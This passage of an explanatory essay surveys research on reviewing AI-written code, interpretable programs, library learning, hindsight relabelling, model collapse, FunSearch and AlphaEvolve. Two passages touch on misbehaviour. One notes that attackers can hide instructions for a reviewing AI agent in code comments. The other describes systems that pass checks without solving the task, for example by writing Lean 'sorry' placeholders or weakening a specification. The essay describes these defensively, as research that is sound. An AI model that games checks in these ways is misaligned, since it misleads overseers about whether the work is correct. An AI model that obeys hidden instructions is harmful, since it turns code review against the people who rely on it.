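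Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Taking more care may have helped, since people who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. Their judgements that involved intuition were wrong in seven of 12 cases. Most of the time when they judged an assertion wrong, they tried a specific input that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion. An automatic tool could supply such inputs, and for this function the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have been enough.

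### How developers review AI-written code

Believing that an AI wrote the code makes people look at it longer, though perhaps not more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but labels credited some passages to an invented AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages, with the largest increase for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, the study's measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

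Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them use an AI assistant on tasks where security mattered. None of them mentioned security in their first request, even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The assistant then wrote code that worked but lacked the protections they hadn't asked for. Developers who once thought about security while writing code now have to remember it while reviewing, often under time pressure. Readable code helps little with this, because nothing in the code shows that a check is missing.

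### Repairs that only look right

A readable program should be easier to repair. The decision tree for Pong and the Lion optimiser are good examples, but in both cases the researchers who built the system also made the repair. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* also reports that people can edit tree programs extracted from networks.

An edited program can pass its tests and still be faulty, because a bad repair may just produce the outputs that the tests expect. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call such a repair a "fake fix". They designed an experiment in which people repair security holes in Python code, by hand or with a language model. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like. When they submit, the system runs a second, hidden set that attacks the same weakness in different ways.

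So far, they have reported only a pilot with eight doctoral students. Two of the 16 repairs made by hand were fake fixes, which pass the visible tests but leave the fault in place, compared with none of the 16 made with GPT-4o mini. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the numbers are too small to settle the question, but the pilot does show that people also write fake fixes.

### What the names in a program prove

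Code is readable largely because of its names. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that those names can mislead. Wentworth's example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't use the labels. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would behave the same way, but most readers would no longer understand it.

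For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Labelling a variable "tree" doesn't prove that it tracks trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as finding out what a neuron responds to. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks, because their unlabelled parts don't give people a false sense of understanding.

The two kinds of tree in *ReShap* support part of this argument. Both are symbolic and easy to trace, but a reader can learn about the task only from the kind with meaningful inputs. The trees also suggest that how far a reader can trust an input's name depends on where its value comes from. On the spacecraft task, the label for vertical speed is reliable because the simulator calculates that value and passes it to the tree.

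In ordinary code, a reader can often check whether a name is accurate, because the definition is next to it. Suppose a generated program contains `surname = name.split()[-1]`. The code takes only the last word, so for "Ludwig van Beethoven" it gives "Beethoven" instead of "van Beethoven". A reader can find this error by reading the right-hand side instead of trusting the variable's name. A neuron that seems to detect surnames has no such short definition, because its behaviour depends on thousands of weights and on the neurons before it.

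Size also affects whether people can understand a program. A later comment on the post agrees with its main point but calls the title too strong. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers can reasonably be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, but if one needs a trillion and the other a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. The commenter suggests the milder claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

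Defenders of symbolic models reply that even very large programs can be readable. They point to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light in film scenes, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. No one person needs to know the whole program. An engineer who wants to change how objects collide can find and read the collision code and mostly ignore the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim that size alone makes a program unreadable. But people designed those simulators, chose their parts to match things they already understood, and corrected them when a variable's name no longer matched its value. A program found by search has no such history. A language model imitates human naming, which makes its code easier to navigate, but a name that sounds right may still be wrong. It's also unclear whether a program that captured most of what people know about the world could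 be divided into parts as neatly as a game engine.

### Readable code that nobody reads

The experiments on finding errors all gave people time to read, but Anthropic now produces too much code for that. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, the code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 amount. If one engineer's daily code took half an hour to read in 2024, it would now take over 22 hours at the same speed. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, but they can't be reading all of it as closely as Oertel's participants read a single method.

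Much of this code may be tests or routine work that needs little attention, but AI-written changes are not yet good enough to accept without careful review. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. The benchmark measures whether a project's maintainer would accept AI-written changes, which is a stricter standard than passing the tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Even a leading model therefore often produces changes that a careful maintainer would send back, although the rate may differ in everyday work, which the benchmark doesn't sample.

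Code can also go unread when there is little of it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that an AI reviewer had opened the code published with a paper. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have done so, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data was wrong. Another scientist checked an AI reviewer's claim by asking Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

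### Language models as reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should take over code review entirely. It discusses the main objections. An agent may approve a change that a human reviewer would have questioned. A model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make. An attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment, a risk that human reviewers don't face. The paper recommends using several different models and requiring them to agree, but says no defence fully solves the problem of hidden instructions.

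Models find many faults in their own work when asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) used an automatic solver to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code contained security holes, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. Because every piece had a hole, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

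Giving people an AI review to start from has had disappointing results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers found more minor problems with an AI review than without one, but did not find more of the serious ones. They concentrated on the places the model had pointed out and searched the rest of the code less. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed changes in industry. Developers acted on many of the automatic comments but reported that others were wrong or irrelevant, and the changes took longer on average to close. Reviewing models have improved a great deal since 2024 and probably find more serious faults now, but people may still concentrate on the places the models point out.

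### A proof that a computer has checked

Computers can do some of the strongest checks without relying on a reader's attention. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its AI system found the proof, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof has a certificate from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

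A programmer or an AI system can write a program together with a proof that it meets a precise specification, and Lean can check the proof. Once the proof has been checked, nobody has to search the program for violations of that specification, however long or badly written the code is. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out a tool that could decide every question about what programs do, while Lean only checks a proof that the author supplies.

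People still have to check that the specification describes what they want. For example, someone might ask for a sorting program and specify only that the result must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input. Checking a specification takes the same kind of judgement that the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues found so hard, but the specification is much shorter than the code and doesn't change each time someone rewrites the program.

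A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. While Lean verified that the steps were valid, the experts learned which ideas make the proof work, and they may be able to use those ideas on other problems.

Most everyday software is harder to certify than a theorem, because nobody has written down exactly what it should do. A computer could prove that the name-shortening function returns the first letter and the last word of every name that begins with a letter, but the function would still wrongly drop the "van" from "Ludwig van Beethoven".

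## Learning from one's own programs

Once Lean has checked that a sorting function is correct, a programmer can use it in later programs without proving it correct again. A learning system could similarly reuse its own programs, but it is unclear whether it gains more from keeping a program than from keeping the checked answers.

### Labels, failures and shortcuts

The simplest way to reuse a program is to run it on new inputs and train a network on the results. Every label follows the program exactly, so a network trained on the output of the name-shortening function also learns the function's mistakes, such as "L. Beethoven". RobustFill and the ARC networks of Li and colleagues learned from data labelled by programs.

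A program that fails its task can also be useful for training. Suppose a system has to sort lists and is given the examples [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3] and [5, 9, 4] → [4, 5, 9]. It writes `x[::-1]`, which reverses a list and returns [2, 1, 3] and [4, 9, 5]. The program doesn't sort the lists, but it solves the task of turning the same inputs into these outputs. In *hindsight relabelling*, the system stores this new task with the program as its solution and trains on the pair.

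Library learning shortens later searches. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) estimates the work of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely functions at each step and depth is the size of the program. With 20 functions and a solution of six calls, there are 20^6, or 64 million, candidates. If three of those calls often occur together, the system can combine them into one named function. The solution then takes four calls from 21 functions, which leaves about 194,000 candidates.

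The new function also enlarges the search for solutions that don't use it. Finding a six-call solution without it now requires a search through 21^6, or about 86 million, candidates. A library full of functions that are never needed again therefore slows the system down.

### DreamCoder's sleep

DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and usually 100 to 200 training tasks. It then repeats three phases:

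- **Waking.** A neural network looks at a task's examples and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use. The system tries the most probable programs first and keeps those that reproduce the examples.
- **Abstraction.** The system looks for code that its solutions have in common. It adds a new function if this reduces the total length of the library and the solutions.
- **Dreaming.** The system assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create new tasks and searches for solutions. It trains the network on these tasks and on the real ones it has solved.

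The common code is often hard to see. One early solution doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number, each with its own loop. DreamCoder rewrote both into equivalent forms until they shared a piece of code. That code was `map`, a standard function that applies an operation to every item in a list. There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs, but storing shared parts only once let the system search them in minutes. This step depends on the programs being symbolic, because a computer can rewrite symbolic code while guaranteeing that it still does the same thing.

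New functions build on older ones. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then its nth largest. Using that last function, it found a five-call sorting program in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take over 10^72 years.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. To find out what caused such gains, Ellis and colleagues removed either the library learning or the neural network. The full system did best in every area they tested. The gap was largest for drawing pictures and building block towers, where it solved nearly all the new tasks and no other version or method solved more than 60%. It also beat versions that stored whole solutions without extracting the common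 parts. Every version checked its programs in the same way, so these differences can't come from the verifier.

### Libraries that nobody reused

DreamCoder started with almost no knowledge, whereas a language model already knows most standard functions. Several later systems still used language models to build libraries, but some of their apparent success came from something other than the libraries.

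One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It stores lemmas, small theorems that help prove larger ones, much as functions help build programs. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) reports that in 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o mini, there were 13 cases where a proof contained a stored lemma word for word. No lemma appeared in more than one proof, so the system was writing lemmas for one problem at a time.

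Yet LEGO-Prover had seemed to work: with GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, it solved 29.3% of a sample of competition problems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation as the simpler method's. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that another system, TroVE, didn't directly reuse its tools either.

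Si also worked on a later system, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that does reuse its lemmas. *DreamProver* adapts DreamCoder's cycle to proofs. In the "sleep" phase, it groups similar lemmas, uses a language model to write a more general lemma for each group, and drops lemmas that it rarely uses. In proofs of new theorems, it used 35 of its final 41 lemmas for inequalities, but only 29 of 75 for number theory.

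*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds libraries of code and theorems about the code. The solution to one task sorted numbers by their last digit. VeriBase extracted the function that inserts a number in the right place and replaced "last digit" with a parameter, so that the function can sort by anything. It then generalised the theorems about the function in the same way, and Lean checked the result.

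Both teams tested their systems without these steps. The DreamProver column shows how many of 154 inequality problems that system proved, and the VeriBase column shows how many of 100 programming tasks that system solved and proved correct.

| What the system could draw on | DreamProver | VeriBase |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 55 | 69 |
| Large library, without grouping or merging | 53 | 65 |
| Lemmas from a single pass, or old solutions in their original form | 61 | 72 |
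| Full library | 104 | 85 |

A cluttered library was no better than having no library, as the breadth^depth estimate would suggest. Reusing old solutions unchanged helped only a little. Most of the gain came from rewriting them to be more general, which is easy to do with code and theorems.

The objection about computation applies less to VeriBase than to LEGO-Prover. Every version had 30 minutes per task. With GLM 5.2, the language model used in the table, the full library lowered the average cost of a task by 14%, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro it raised the cost on all three main benchmarks. Building the general library added a one-time cost of about $431.

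### Learning from failed programs

Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, applied hindsight relabelling to ARC puzzles. They used a small language model with 220 million weights and a domain-specific language for changing grids. They first trained the model on human-written solutions to the 400 training puzzles and on randomly altered versions of them. They then repeated the following steps 100 times:

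1. The model writes up to 24 programs for each of 400 new puzzles.
2. A computer runs the programs on the example inputs and discards any that crash or take too long.
3. The system stores every remaining program with the outputs it actually produced.
4. The model trains on a selection of these records, favouring programs that got more of the real outputs right.

CodeIt solved 59 of the 400 puzzles. When Butt and colleagues removed relabelling and stored only programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's examples, it solved 42 and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. A baseline that only made random changes to the human-written programs also solved 42. These totals count every program the system had stored. The trained model alone solved 49 puzzles with relabelling and 24 without it. When a model rarely succeeds, keeping only correct programs leaves it little to learn from.

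*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) extended this approach to Python and larger models. Its system, SOAR, writes 3,000 programs per puzzle and makes 3,000 attempts to improve them, using each program's incorrect outputs. It then trains the model on relabelled programs and successful repairs.

Relabelling mattered much less here. In a test on the 400 training puzzles, a model with 14 billion weights solved 29.3% before training. Training on correct programs alone raised this to 34.7%, while randomly chosen relabelled programs raised it only to 32.4%. The best selection combined the most and least successful programs for each puzzle and reached 36.5%, about seven more puzzles than with correct programs alone. SOAR's models probably needed relabelling less because they already solved many puzzles.

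The next table shows the percentage of 400 test puzzles that each model solved, first without training and then after training on different records.

| Model | No training | Its own records | Records from all five models | Plus practice on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
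| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

A vote among all five models' programs reached 52%. The practice in the last column used only the test puzzles' examples, not their hidden answers.

Pourcel and colleagues describe this as self-improvement, but for four of the five models, most of the gain came after they trained on the pooled records. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about six points after training on its own records and another 13 after training on the pooled ones. The pooled records also covered more rounds of training, so other models' programs may not account for all of the difference. Still, a model learning only from itself improved much less than the headline scores suggest.

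### Programs that generate training data

CodeIt and SOAR train a model to write programs. Other researchers use programs only to produce data, which a network then learns to predict.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two small, untrained networks. The generator writes programs in a minimal language, and the learner predicts their output one number at a time. For example, the program `+[.++]` outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first `+` raises a counter from 0 to 1, and the loop in brackets prints the counter and adds two. Any string of instructions runs without errors, so the supply of data is unlimited.

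The learner never trains on natural data, but it gets better at predicting text, images, music and speech as the two networks train for longer. The generated programs share patterns such as copying and repetition with the processes that produce natural data, which may explain the transfer. Random programs in the same language made the learner improve much more slowly, so the symbolic form alone isn't enough to produce this result. A sample of 164 million random programs contained none that produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The generator had written one by round 512 because it was rewarded for programs that taught the learner something.

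In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) have a language model improve one Python program that generates training data. People wrote the first version, which has 28 rules for producing sequences, including nested brackets, sorted lists and simple arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites the program up to ten times. To score each version, the researchers train a very small network on its output, train the network further on a real task, and measure how well it does. They keep a rewrite only if it scores at least as well as the best version so far.

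They measured success on text by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely characters. On Wikipedia articles, the final programs led to a perplexity of 5.28, compared with 5.47 for the human-written program and 5.60 without artificial data. On one of the two collections of computer code, the final programs did no better than using no artificial data.

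The gains on puzzles were larger. In Blocksworld, where the network must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, it solved 21.6% of the problems after training on data from the final programs, 1.9% with data from the human-written program, and none without artificial data. However, results varied a lot between runs, and a third of the runs that used data from the final programs failed to learn the task.

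Gu and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld search without showing Claude any Blocksworld data, only its own programs and their scores. Claude wrote no rules about planning, yet the network solved 19.6% of the problems. This suggests that the language model mainly contributes by proposing varied programs, while the test on a real network determines which ones help. The results varied too much between runs to prove that seeing the task is useless.

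### Self-play and checked answers

Networks can improve in a similar loop without writing programs. AlphaZero, a system from 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its network's estimates to search possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to choose that move directly. Butt and colleagues group AlphaZero with CodeIt as methods that alternate between searching and learning from the results.

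Language models can also train on their own reasoning. A model works through problems in words, and the system keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. The attempts needn't be code, but the system still needs a way to check the answers. It can keep an attempt with faulty reasoning if the answer happens to be correct.

Training a model on its own unchecked output can make it worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this *model collapse*. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, explain that rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of names have three words, and each new model trains on 100 names generated by the previous one. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no three-word names. If that happens, a model that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen will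 never produce one again.

Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is:

- Seddik and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that collapse is unavoidable with only artificial data but avoidable if the share of artificial data stays below a limit.
- *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when researchers added artificial data to the real data instead of replacing it.
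- *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse can persist even in mixed data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that a small share of artificial data can be enough to cause it.
- *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive generations settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading.

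These results depend on how much real data remains and on what counts as collapse, and most concern unfiltered output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good examples can prevent the problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) used a training loop with no symbolic parts. An image network started with only 500 handwritten digits and trained 40 times on its own filtered images. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a network trained on the full collection.

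### Is it the code or the check?

A verifier seems to matter more than symbolic form for whether a system improves at all. AlphaZero and the image network improved without programs, while Cowsik's learner gained little from random programs. Even exact labels didn't make every program worth learning from, since SOAR did worse with randomly chosen relabelled programs than with correct ones.

With the same verifier, however, a system can learn more from each attempt if it writes programs. CodeIt did this by relabelling its failed attempts, and VeriBase by generalising its successful ones. DreamCoder also used its library to generalise the solutions it found during its wake phase.

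Some of these advantages aren't unique to programs. Hindsight relabelling comes from reinforcement learning, where a robot that pushes a block to the wrong place has still shown how to get it to that place. The robot's policy can be a neural network, because the physical world supplies the exact result. On ARC, a wrong grid from a direct predictor is harder to reuse because there may be no simple rule that produces it, whereas a wrong program always contains a rule that the system can apply to the other examples. Generalising a solution by replacing "last digit" with a parameter is an even clearer advantage of code.

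None of these studies settles the question. That would require comparing two copies of one model, given the same puzzles, verifier and computing time, with one learning from its own programs and the other from its own correct grids. It isn't obvious that the copy learning from programs would do better, because Li and colleagues' direct predictor also improved a lot from test-time training.

### Passing the check without solving the task

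A system that learns from checked programs also learns from wrong programs that pass the checks. Such programs were common in the text-editing tests by Lee and colleagues, and they also occur when SOAR is used on ARC. SOAR's researchers chose four groups of programs for repair practice, one of which contained programs that reproduced every example but got the test grid wrong.

On the training puzzles, SOAR can identify wrong programs that reproduce all the examples, because it has the answers. It doesn't have the answers to the test puzzles, so when it practises on them it ranks programs by the examples alone. Relabelling doesn't help, because the examples relabelled with such a program are identical to the originals, and the model is trained to give the wrong program for that puzzle. The practice still raised scores by three to six points, so the correct programs evidently helped more than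 the wrong ones hurt.

A formal proof is a much stronger check, but a system can get around it too. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a system could also weaken the specification. In VeriBase, Zhang and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the specification is unchanged and the proof contains no placeholders or unauthorised assumptions.

Rewards for teaching can fail in a similar way. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by adding random numbers, from which the learner gains nothing. They instead rewarded programs whose output pushed the learner's weights in the direction the weights had been moving over a long stretch of training. Random numbers push the weights in no consistent direction, so adding them brings little reward.

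### Why the gains level off

An imperfect verifier limits how far a system can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves, for a simplified model, that repeated training eventually converges to the knowledge encoded in the verifier. If the verifier is biased, early gains don't last. A stricter filter changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint.

A system can also run out of new things to learn from its tasks. VeriBase's library became more useful as the number of source programs grew from 100 to 4,191, but most of the increase in speed came from the first 500, which already covered the common operations on lists, text and numbers. SOAR's gains also slowed, and its programs for the puzzles it had solved became more alike. Its programs for unsolved puzzles stayed more varied, which Pourcel and colleagues attribute to relabelling, but not varied enough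 to keep the system improving at the same rate.

In PRECOCIAL, the advantage shrank when the network received more real data. After 2,000 training steps on the real task, the final programs led the alternatives by 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity. After 20,000 steps, the lead was only 0.06 to 0.14. The artificial data mainly helped the networks learn faster. At a fixed number of steps, the lead was smaller for larger networks, and even the largest had only 3.4 million weights, so it is unclear whether the method would help a modern language model.

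Self-play avoids the shortage of tasks by making new ones as the learner improves. AlphaZero's opponent got stronger along with it, and Cowsik and colleagues' generator kept finding programs that taught the learner more. But their learner can only learn patterns that programs can produce without outside information. It can learn to copy, count and add, but it can't learn the name of a particular city, however long it trains.

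## Generated programs in mathematics and in data centres

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generate many programs, as Cowsik and colleagues' generator does. But people give the DeepMind systems a real task, such as solving an open problem in mathematics or scheduling jobs in a data centre, and a way to score the results.

### How FunSearch works

FunSearch, the system that wrote the program for the sparse maze, suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to score. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), people write an evaluator, which scores answers, and a skeleton, which contains the routine steps. FunSearch writes only the function that makes the important choices.

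Their main example is the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no "set", and the largest one in the game's 81-card deck has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same problem with any number of features, which they call dimensions, and write each card as a point whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. Nobody knows the size of the largest cap set beyond six dimensions.

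The skeleton gives every point a priority and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a trio. At first, the `priority` function returns the same number for every point. If the skeleton then takes the points in counting order, it ends up with exactly the points that contain no 2, which gives 256 points in eight dimensions. FunSearch improves the function in a loop:

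1. The database picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code.
2. The system puts them into a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one second, and adds the first line of an empty `priority_v2`.
3. A language model, Google's Codey, writes the rest of `priority_v2`.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and measures the cap sets it produces. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
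5. The database stores the others, and the loop starts again.

A search like this can get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. The database therefore keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

Only the examples in the prompt improve, while the language model's weights never change, unlike those of SOAR, which trained on its own programs. The researchers chose a fast model over a more capable one because they needed around a million programs to get their results.

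### 512 points in eight dimensions

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until one of FunSearch's programs produced one with 512. A computer can easily confirm this result. Any two points determine the third point that would complete a trio, so the computer only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

Only four of 140 runs reached 512. A team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing it.

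The researchers also learned about the set by studying the program. A point's priority depends partly on whether the same value appears at matching positions counted from the front and from the back. They used this pattern to simplify the code by hand and write an explicit description of the set. It resembles the Hill cap, a set of 112 points that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

### A symmetry in the code

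Mathematicians care most about how fast the largest cap sets grow as the dimension increases. They measure this by the *capacity*, which is the limit of c^(1/n) as n increases, where c is the number of points in the largest cap set in n dimensions. The 512-point set in eight dimensions doesn't improve the lower bound on the capacity, because 512^(1/8) is about 2.181 and the older Hill cap gives 2.196. The best bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. Before FunSearch, researchers had used logic-solving software to find admissible sets that showed the capacity is at least 2.2180.

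Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries, seven of them non-zero. A complete set has 792 vectors, one for each way to choose the seven positions. FunSearch found a complete set in 60% of its runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the program and saw that it treated positions 0, 4 and 8 as a group, along with three other groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any of these groups always gave another vector in the set. There are 81 combinations of such rotations, so a search that assumes this symmetry can include or exclude up to 81 vectors with a single decision.

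They restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, which made the search small enough to handle longer vectors. A complete set of vectors with 15 entries each raised the lower bound to 2.2195, and an incomplete set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each raised it to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came after people had read the code. Although small, the increase corresponds to sets about 2.7 times as large in 1,000 dimensions. The capacity may still be much higher, since the best upper bound is 2.756.

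This is strong evidence that people can learn something new from a generated program. However, the function was short, and its readers were specialists who had designed the search. Software can also look for symmetries in a plain list of 792 vectors, although someone has to think of trying it.

### Packing items into bins

FunSearch also wrote rules for *online bin packing*, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives and two bins have room, with gaps of 23 and 60. Best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 3, which will probably stay empty. FunSearch's rules typically choose the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise, they choose a bin that will still have useful space left.

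The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

| Test | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard problems | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest standard problems | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 100,000 items with more realistic sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the standard problems, FunSearch trained only on the smallest size, yet its lead over first fit and best fit grew with the number of items. This supports the claim that programs generalise to larger inputs. But best fit and first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, are simple textbook rules, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues didn't compare FunSearch's rules with a neural network on these problems.

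### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code in any programming language. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of attempts instead of FunSearch's millions, partly because it uses much better language models. It can also spend hours testing a single program.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and then no further job can use them. AlphaEvolve started with Borg's existing rule and tested new versions in a simulator, using records of past jobs and machines.

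The resulting rule is short. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs two processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
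| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine ranks last because the job would use up half of its processors and hardly any of its memory. A reader can also see that the rule prefers machines with plenty of room to nearly full ones, and that a job needing no memory would cause a division by zero. The published code calls the shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, which wrongly suggests that they measure what the job leaves over, but their definitions make the mistake easy to spot.

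The engineers tested the rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve hadn't used, then deployed it everywhere. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have gone unused. By May 2025, it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A bad rule could have wasted capacity but couldn't have sent a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found suitable.

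Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network as the scheduling policy. Novikov and colleagues write that the engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is one of the few direct comparisons from a working system, but the paper covers it in a single sentence, without giving the network's score or describing its design, inputs or training effort. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the performance gap was or whether a better network would have closed it.

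### Faster training for Gemini

AlphaEvolve also sped up a *kernel*, a small program for a specialised chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The chip can't process a large matrix at once, so the kernel cuts it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix and the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. It trained on half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the engineers kept the other half for testing.

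The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time. The rule changes only how the kernel divides up the work, so it can't alter the mathematical operation.

People checked the results of riskier changes. AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, a central operation in transformers, 32% faster by editing low-level code that engineers rarely touch. A computer compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of AI agents and formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion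 energy, chemistry and enzymes.

### What the deployments of 2026 prove

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses of the system. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It had changed how the database Spanner reorganises its files, which reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. It had also found better rules for choosing what to remove from a full cache (a store of data for quick access). That took two days, compared with months of earlier human work.

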